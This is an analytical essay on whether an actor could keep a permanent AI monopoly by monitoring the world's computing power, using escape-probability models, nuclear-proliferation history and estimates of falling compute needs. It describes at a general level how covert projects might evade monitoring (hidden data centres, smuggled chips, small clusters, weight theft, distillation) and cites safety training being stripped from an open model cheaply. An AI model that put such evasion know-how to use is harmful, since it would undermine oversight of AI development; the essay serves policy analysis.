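# Monitoring the World's Computing Power to Keep a Permanent AI Monopoly: Methods, Limits and Yearly Cost

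## What a permanent AI monopoly requires

An actor has an artificial intelligence (AI) monopoly if it has the most capable AI and prevents anyone else from building its equal. This actor, here called the holder, might be a state, a company or a coalition. Nobody has such a monopoly today, and several American and Chinese companies compete to build the best models. To keep a monopoly, the holder would have to find and stop every rival project for as long as the monopoly was to last. Most proposals for finding AI projects rely on watching computing power, because advanced AI needs buildings full of special chips, which are easier to see than ideas. It is an open question whether this would be enough to keep a monopoly permanently, and what it would cost each year.

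### Leads, monopolies and singletons

To have a monopoly, an actor must keep its rivals from catching up as well as lead them. An actor that only leads has the best AI for now, and its rivals remain free to close the gap. American companies are in roughly that position. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China is narrowing the gap by embracing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends.

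Keeping rivals out permanently requires much more than keeping them out for ten years. The holder's methods must work with the chips, algorithms and politics of that decade and with any that come later.

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. An AI monopoly is narrower, since the holder could ban other countries from building rival AI while leaving them control of their taxes, borders and elections. But to enforce that ban effectively, the holder would have to monitor data centres in other countries and shut them down when necessary, which comes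 close to a singleton's power to prevent any threat. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to stop challengers from emerging, though he did not estimate how good they would need to be. He also warned that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as an ordinary state does.

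### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and it can be measured in operations or in chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total FLOP it takes. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot composes an answer.

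AI chips are processors built for these calculations. Because they differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so a newer chip with twice that power counts as two.

A real machine shows how the two ways of counting are related. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions a supercomputer of 20,000 H100s at Amazon's cloud business. If each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, the machine would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts throughout, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

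### Why compute is the input to watch

Skilled people make AI by combining compute, data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

Computing power can be monitored partly because large amounts of it are detectable. An AI supercomputer fills a hall that can span several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars, and needs permits and a large power supply. But a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

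Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Information is harder to control because once someone has downloaded a paper, they can copy it for free, and removing the original changes little. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so a rule about compute can contain a number. Few firms supply it. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. They also report that Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). Each of these steps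 is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms can perform it that controlling those firms controls supply.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same four reasons and adds a fifth, that frontier AI requires compute. The board cites Sastry and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The fifth reason matters because detecting chips is of no use against a rival who needs few of them.

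The ratings that Sastry and colleagues give the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, make the contrast plain:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

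These are judgements rather than measurements, and they suit a law-abiding regulator better than a monopolist. For example, one reason to leave talent alone is that civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to people. A monopolist without such scruples would still face the problem that nobody can measure talent well, but might find scientists a more useful target than a democratic regulator would.

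Algorithms look hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, studied how a developer could protect its technical know-how and identified 44 ways of attacking it. The know-how is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. The study is about a company guarding its own secrets. A monopoly holder would also have to prevent outsiders from having the same ideas independently, which securing its own offices would not do.

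### What stolen weights would do

Trained models, listed in the table, are the largest gap in any regime that monitors only chips. A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, stored as a digital file. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights encode a model's core capabilities, and warned that a thief could directly exploit the results of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and compute.

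Someone who steals a trained model needs computing power only to run it, because the monopoly holder has already done the training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. At the Amazon machine's power draw per chip, 48 H100s would use about 60 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifty American homes, while the training run used more than 25,000 kilowatts.

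A thief with a few dozen chips would not immediately match the holder, who could run enough copies to fill whole data centres and go on to train a better model. The monopoly might survive the theft if power comes from running many copies, but it might not if a single copy could design a weapon that deters the holder or find a much cheaper way to train the next model. Safeguards trained into the model would probably not help much. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, using $200 and one GPU.

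Today's leading companies could not rule out such a theft. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that security assessments place both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 is enough against criminals but not against skilled hackers backed by a government. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report treats state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI. Breaking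 in is not the same as stealing weights, but the incident gives little reason to think a determined state would fail.

Rivals can also copy a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were systematically doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies accused six firms of copying from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copier still has to train a model, so a regime that monitors chips might notice, though the training run is presumably smaller than it would be without distillation. A holder could prevent this copying by keeping its best model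 to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling access to it.

The holder of a monopoly has to guard its own model weights and staff as well as monitor other people's chips. Mehta reports that the measures needed against state hackers, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, could slow the development of new models. The holder also cannot recall weights that someone has already published.

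### The argument in five premises

The case that a holder could keep a monopoly permanently by watching compute goes like this:

1. Any project that could threaten the monopoly needs some minimum of compute.
2. The holder can always find that much compute.
3. The holder can stop a project in time once it has found it.
4. The yearly cost of finding and stopping projects stays affordable.
5. The holder stays willing and able to pay it.

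The monopoly lasts if all five remain true. If any one is false, watching compute will not be enough to secure it, though another kind of monopoly might still be possible, perhaps one that controls scientists.

The minimum in premise 1 is the compute threshold, the least compute with which a covert project could end the monopoly. A covert project is an AI effort hidden from the holder and large enough to threaten it. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability each year, while the compute needed for the most advanced model of the day keeps rising. The threshold therefore rises if a rival must match the holder's newest system, but falls if the rival needs only a fixed level of ability, such as an AI good enough to design a weapon the holder fears. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy framework that the FLOP needed to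 train dangerous models may fall over time. Premise 1 also assumes that the rival trains its own model, so it doesn't cover a rival who steals one.

Premise 2 is demanding because it says "always", and a single project that escapes notice may be enough to end the monopoly. Premise 3 requires the holder to act in time. Finding a project a week before it finishes doesn't help if the holder needs a month to act. The premises also affect one another. When the threshold falls, the holder has to look for smaller clusters of chips, of which there are many more, so the search costs more and intrudes further into ordinary business. That makes premise 5 harder to meet. Premise 5 is a claim about politics, and even a rich holder can lose interest, split into factions or change its policy after an election.

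### Watching with consent and without it

Most technical work on monitoring AI assumes that the monitored party has agreed to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and says one of its uses is to let parties show that they are complying. A state that has agreed to monitoring wants others to believe it is complying, so it declares its data centres, admits auditors and has a reason to explain odd measurements.

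Most people who write about monitoring compute do not want a monopoly. AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes an international deal meant to keep power from concentrating. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to entrench authoritarian regimes, and they disagree about which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable. When these writers call a method feasible, they often have in mind a state that has signed an agreement or a company that obeys the law.

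A party monitored without its consent gains from every mistake the monitor makes. Some methods still work well, since nobody needs permission to photograph a data centre from orbit, and a monopoly holder that controls the chip factories can count the chips that leave them. Audits need someone to let the inspectors in, and the neutral data centres that the UN board suggests need two parties willing to build them together. Devices inside the chips work on an unwilling owner only if they resist tampering, and the owner may have years alone with them. For rivals who lack access and trust, the board calls for hardware that detects tampering, tighter supply chains to prevent smuggling, and joint audits to show that the equipment contains no secret backdoors. Joint audits suit a monopoly poorly, because a holder imposing its own devices might want a backdoor, and the countries receiving them would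 assume it had put one in.

Much of the difficulty in verification comes from having to check a rival's computers without learning its secrets. A monopoly holder that imposes monitoring has no reason to protect those secrets, so its task is easier in this respect.

The response to American export controls on AI chips, which China never agreed to, suggests in a milder form how those being monitored would respond. Sastry and colleagues describe attempts to get around the controls by smuggling chips, using chips the rules did not cover and renting computers through the cloud.

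### Set-up costs and standing costs

The holder pays a set-up cost once to get the system working, and a standing cost every year that enforcement continues. The UN board reports expert estimates for verification built into hardware that range from an optimistic tens of millions of dollars and two years to total impossibility. These estimates cover getting the mechanism into production, but not paying people to read the results and respond to alarms every year afterwards.

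The yearly cost of enforcing a permanent monopoly matters far more than the cost of setting it up. If setup costs S and each year of enforcement costs C, then T years cost S + CT, or an average of S/T + C a year. With invented figures of $50 billion for S and $10 billion for C, the average is $15 billion a year over a decade and $10.5 billion over a century, and it gets closer to C the longer the monopoly lasts. Equipment that wears out also belongs in C, since the holder must keep replacing it. If a satellite lasts ten years, for example, the holder will buy ten of them in a century to keep one working.

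C can also change over time. It will tend to rise if the compute threshold falls or the number of chips in the world grows, and it may fall if machines take over the monitoring. Premise 4 can still hold when C rises, as long as the holder's income keeps pace. If C grows faster than income for long enough, the regime becomes unaffordable, however cheap it was at the start.

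## How reliable detection must be if it must never fail

Premises 2 and 3 require the holder to find every covert project and stop it in time. No search works every time, so a holder needs to know how often it can afford to fail. The escape probability, written q, is the chance that one covert project reaches its goal before the holder finds and stops it. If rivals start n projects a year, and each has the same independent chance of escaping, the chance that none escapes in T years is

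(1 − q)^(nT)

If rivals start one project a year and the holder stops 99 in every 100 (a q of 1 per cent), the holder has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an escape, but only about a 37 per cent chance of going a century. To be 99 per cent sure of lasting a thousand years, it would need a q of about 1 in 100,000.

| Escape probability (q) | No escape in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
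|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The table assumes one attempt a year. Ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping detection, are about as dangerous as one with a 1 per cent chance, so the holder can gain as much by having fewer challengers as by catching a larger share of them.

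Real inspectors aim much lower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, wants a 90 to 95 per cent chance of noticing if a state diverts the most sensitive nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). With one attempt a year and a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, a monopoly would more likely than not end within 14 years. The IAEA's goal applies to material at sites it already knows about. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses the same figure for secret enrichment plants, assuming that inspectors miss about 10 per cent of them. That seems optimistic, since a hidden plant is harder to find than a gap in an inventory.

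### Lasting for ever

No constant q above zero is low enough for a monopoly that is meant to last for ever. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, shows that for anything from a computer file to a civilisation, a constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual failure certain. The risk must keep falling, fast enough that the yearly risks, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach the same condition for avoiding human extinction, and the same mathematics applies to a monopoly.

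For example, suppose the yearly risk of failure starts at 1 per cent and falls steadily, halving every decade. The risks for all future years add up to about 0.15, so the chance of never failing is about e^(−0.15), or 86 per cent. After a century, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100,000.

Failure can be certain eventually even if the yearly risk approaches zero. This happens if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, because these risks have an infinite total. But the total grows so slowly that failure would not become more likely than not for about 10³⁰ years. A holder who cares about the next thousand years should therefore worry less about whether failure is certain eventually than about how high the risk is in the first few decades and whether it is rising or falling.

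A holder might freeze technology everywhere to keep the risk from rising. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this also keeps the risk from falling below the level it has reached, so a freeze would probably not be enough for permanence. They find that a richer society may choose to spend more on safety, which could reduce the risk. A holder whose income kept growing might do the same, if it stayed interested in safety.

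### Finding a project before it finishes

Suppose the holder has a chance d of finding a given project in each year, the project takes L years, and the holder needs s years to stop it. Then

q = (1 − d)^(L − s)

With a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year, a two-year project has a 25 per cent chance of finishing if the holder can stop it as soon as it is discovered, and a 50 per cent chance if stopping it takes a year. For a ten-year project, the chance is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Slowing rivals down can therefore help the holder as much as searching harder.

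To estimate how long a covert project would take, Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting. A run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. At today's rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress, it would be about two years, which Parshall sets as the deadline for detection. With the same 50 per cent yearly chance of discovery, a run of four and a half months would escape 77 per cent of the time, even if the holder could stop it as soon as it was discovered.

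A project takes longer than its final training run, because someone must also collect the chips, house them and do the research. AI Futures has proposed a deal between the US and China, and estimates that if China hid 1.5 per cent of its compute, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage (relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). That would give the other side plenty of time to search, but AI Futures' *additional research for plan a* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. A rival who starts with stolen weights, or after AI has begun to speed up AI research, would presumably need less time.

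The holder also has to know how far along a project is. US agencies correctly projected the general course of North Korea's nuclear programme for decades but did not foresee its sudden progress near the end, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*. They did better in 1962, when analysts identified the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before they were operational. According to Good Authority, a political science site, this timing probably made a peaceful outcome more likely.

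### Deterring attempts

A high chance of getting caught also discourages people from trying, which lowers n. Parshall takes a rule from the theory of inspections: a rational actor cheats only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a rival would gain as much from success as it would lose from punishment, a 50 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If it would gain 99 times as much, the monopoly holder needs a 99 per cent chance of catching it. A state may value success that highly if it expects its independence to depend on advanced AI. Deterrence also fails against rivals who misjudge the odds, doubt that the holder would act or have little left to lose.

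Deterrence helps a lot when it works. If q, the chance that an attempt escapes detection, is 1 per cent, cutting attempts from one a year to one a decade raises the chance of no attempt escaping in a century from 37 to 90 per cent. The holder could also make recruiting for a covert project risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations to catch researchers who are willing to join one.

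In Parshall's model, in which inspectors visit randomly chosen sites in search of hidden chips, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 1.4 times as many visits. By the same logic, getting q down to 1 in 100,000 would take less than four times as many visits as 95 per cent does, because every visit is another chance to find something. But this assumes that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If the rival has found a way to fool them, more visits won't help.

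### What nuclear history shows

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The US would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to give them up first, and the plan failed. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The US found out about the test a few days later, when an aircraft picked up radioactive debris.

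This was not much of a test of enforcement, since the US never made a serious attempt to stop the Soviet programme. Later attempts to keep other countries from getting the bomb are a better guide, though secret work often went on for years:

| Country | Secret work | Hidden for about | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment, from about 1982 | 9 years | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
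| Syria | A reactor, from about 2001 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence, in 2007 |
| Iran | Centrifuge enrichment, from 1985 | 17 years | An exile opposition group, in 2002 |
| North Korea | An enrichment plant, from 2009 | 1½ years | North Korea showed it to an American scientist in 2010 |
| South Africa | Bombs, the first finished in 1979 | 14 years | Its president announced them in 1993, after dismantling them |

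These times are approximate and run to the date of public exposure or confirmation. Intelligence agencies may have known about some of the work earlier, and many people suspected South Africa long before 1993. The US needed help in some cases, such as Syria's reactor, which it first learned of from Israel, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*. A CIA article, *Improving Role of Intel*, acknowledges that US intelligence missed South Africa's preparation of a test site in 1977.

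Routine inspection revealed none of the five. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies seem irreplaceable for locating secret nuclear sites. This is somewhat encouraging for a monopolist, since spying doesn't need the target's consent, but it took a war to expose Iraq's secret nuclear work.

North Korea's reactor was a different kind of failure, because the US found the project years before North Korea had a bomb but failed to stop it. *NK Nuclear Program Early* (2019), another CIA article, recounts that American analysts realised in 1984, while the reactor was still under construction, that it could produce plutonium. IAEA inspectors later found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but it built the bomb anyway.

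Baker's overall verdict is more favourable. His study compares the systems for verifying three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system for each kind has had no known major failure. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty by checking AI hardware could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. His conclusion concerns agreements that states join voluntarily.

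A record good enough for a treaty can be far too weak for a permanent monopoly. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired them as a member, though North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal. If North Korea counts as an escape, the rate is one in seven. If it doesn't, seven failures out of seven still prove little, because that would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if q were 35 per cent. To show with the same confidence that q was below 1 in 100,000, the holder would need to see about 300,000 attempts in a row fail, so it could never learn from experience that its monitoring was good enough.

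AI may also be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but a finished AI model produces no seismic signal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres are physically conspicuous and it needs relatively few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one would be difficult.

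Inspectors' knowledge also goes out of date. The IAEA's estimate that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dates from June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The agency doesn't know exactly where that plant is, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). A monopoly holder that bombs a suspected project could likewise lose track of whatever survives.

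### One flaw can serve every evader

The formula treats each attempt as independent, but rivals can exploit the same weakness. For example, the IAEA's original agreements concentrated on sites that states had declared, so Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq even worked in buildings next to declared facilities. Baker reports that, according to experts, the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought that most states could not produce their own nuclear fuel, and believed that states would not accept more intrusive inspections. The second assumption became less true as enrichment technology spread.

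Backup systems add less protection when they share a flaw. Suppose the holder has three independent ways of finding a project, and each misses 1 in 50. All three would miss the same project only once in 125,000 times, which is good enough for the thousand-year target. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a single trick defeats all three, q rises to about 1 per cent. Eubanks makes the same point about backup copies of a file. Adding copies can keep the file safe indefinitely if they fail independently, but not if there is a constant yearly risk of something that destroys them all.

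In one respect, though, the objection helps the holder. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the monitoring has no flaw, and a 1 per cent chance that it has one that lets every project through. The average escape probability is still 1 per cent, but the monopoly's chance of lasting a century is 99 per cent instead of 37, because the holder faces the risk once rather than every year. This only works if nothing changes. If new chips and algorithms bring a fresh 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw every year, that chance falls back to 37 per cent.

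The monopoly holder can also fix flaws it discovers. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements that give its inspectors much wider access, and as of 2023 Baker knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under one. But the work is slow, and for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA could learn from Iraq because Iraq had not yet finished a bomb. A monopoly holder would get that chance only if the first rival to find a flaw failed for some other reason.

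## How much compute a rival needs, and how fast that falls

The compute threshold is the least compute with which a covert project could end the monopoly, and it can be absolute or relative. The absolute threshold is the compute needed to build an AI that is dangerous to the holder at all, such as one that can design a weapon the holder can't defend against. The relative threshold is the compute needed to build one that can challenge the holder's current AI.

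### What the best models take today

Nobody knows where the absolute threshold lies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), even as they propose exact limits on training. Today's best models give a starting point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2023 US reporting rule, which started at 10²⁶ FLOP, would have missed most of these models if it were still in force.

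backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods new in 2026 would let a developer match it with about 10²⁶. This is an outsider's guess, but 10²⁶ seems a reasonable figure for building something close to today's best AI.

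Training compute has also become a worse guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, once took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Much of the improvement in models now comes from later training and from data that other models generate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

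*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and updating the threshold as technology changes. A rough threshold is good enough for a regulator using it this way. A monopoly holder would use the threshold to decide which projects to ignore, so if it set the threshold too high, it would never examine the project that threatened its monopoly.

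### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. To measure it over several years, researchers need a common scale of ability, because models soon get nearly full marks on any single test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores, which 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

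score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then related ability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since members of a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

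e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because of k. The first two Llama families imply that the need falls fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

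Other estimates are mostly lower. Scher and colleagues use an earlier figure of threefold a year. CNAS, a US think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, counting both cheaper chips and better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But they studied only pretraining, used fairly easy tests and stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶. Their result also suggests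 that a holder trying to stop algorithmic progress would have to restrict work on datasets as well as algorithms.

Progress may have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs, and Radar Digital reports that broader measures of ability did not accelerate as much.

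### From 16,000 chips to two

The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can do in the time available. At 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the Amazon example, an H100 does about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 180 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 16,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 16,000 would cost about $500 million.

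If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the number of chips after t years is 16,000 / gᵗ.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 16 |
| Threefold | 16,000 | 5,300 | 590 | 66 | less than 1 |
| Sixfold | 16,000 | 2,700 | 74 | 2 | less than 1 |

If the compute needed to match today's best models falls threefold a year, a rival in five years could build such a model with 66 chips, which would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price. If it falls sixfold a year, the rival would need two chips. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough.

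A rival that can train for longer needs fewer chips. Parshall put the longest worthwhile training run, under a treaty that slowed progress, at about two years. Over two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 4,000 H100s today. That figure covers only the final training run, and a project that has to invent its own methods also needs chips for experiments.

### Why the fall may be slower for a rival

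A monopoly would change the conditions that produced these trends. *My picture of the present in AI* lists compute for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress. A monopoly holder that banned large clusters would deprive rivals of that compute. They could still test ideas on a few chips, but the value of many ideas only becomes clear in large training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new model design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rival testing the design at the smaller scale might discard it. Even a rival that knew about the design would benefit less from it as its training runs shrank. So dividing the compute a rival needs by three or six every year probably exaggerates how far it will fall. Ho and colleagues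 assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies. Patel and Han's slow rate at 10¹⁹ FLOP fits Davidson's point, although differences in what the studies measured could also explain it.

Progress might also slow as algorithms approach the minimum compute needed. Nobody knows what that minimum is, but Scher and colleagues note that people learn from much less data than today's AI does, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement. As a very rough comparison, if the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a common guess, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years. A training run of that size would take about 100 H100s for 180 days. The true minimum could be higher, since evolution shaped the brain before birth, or lower, since an algorithm might be more efficient than a brain. But the comparison gives little reason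 to hope that progress will stop while rivals still need thousands of chips.

If the holder kept its methods secret and nobody else could do large experiments, the compute that rivals needed might fall slowly for years. But secrecy would also make a leak more damaging. If the holder's algorithms improved threefold a year for five years and then leaked, the rivals' need would fall 243-fold at once, and the holder might not know about the leak. The holder would be safer searching for projects as small as its own best algorithms would allow, even if it believed that no rival had them. It would then have to pay for a more thorough search each time its own researchers reduced the compute needed.

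### Whether a late rival can catch up

Better algorithms help the holder too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same spending buys better performance. The biggest spender also benefits from the performance effect and tends to discover each new ability first.

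Suppose the holder has 1,000 times as much compute as a rival and both have the same algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the rival will match the holder's present AI in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold, that will take about four years. By then the holder will have better AI, and it will still have 1,000 times as much compute. Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in practice, because the biggest spenders have increased their spending faster than others and often have better algorithms of their own. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index of AI ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

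If this is right, the relative threshold is the one that matters, and the holder can tolerate rivals several years behind. It could use its better AI to find and fix software flaws before a weaker AI could exploit them. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a small lead might bring large rewards. But the holder would have to keep improving its AI. If it stopped, perhaps because it thought more powerful systems were unsafe, its rivals would need less compute each year to match it.

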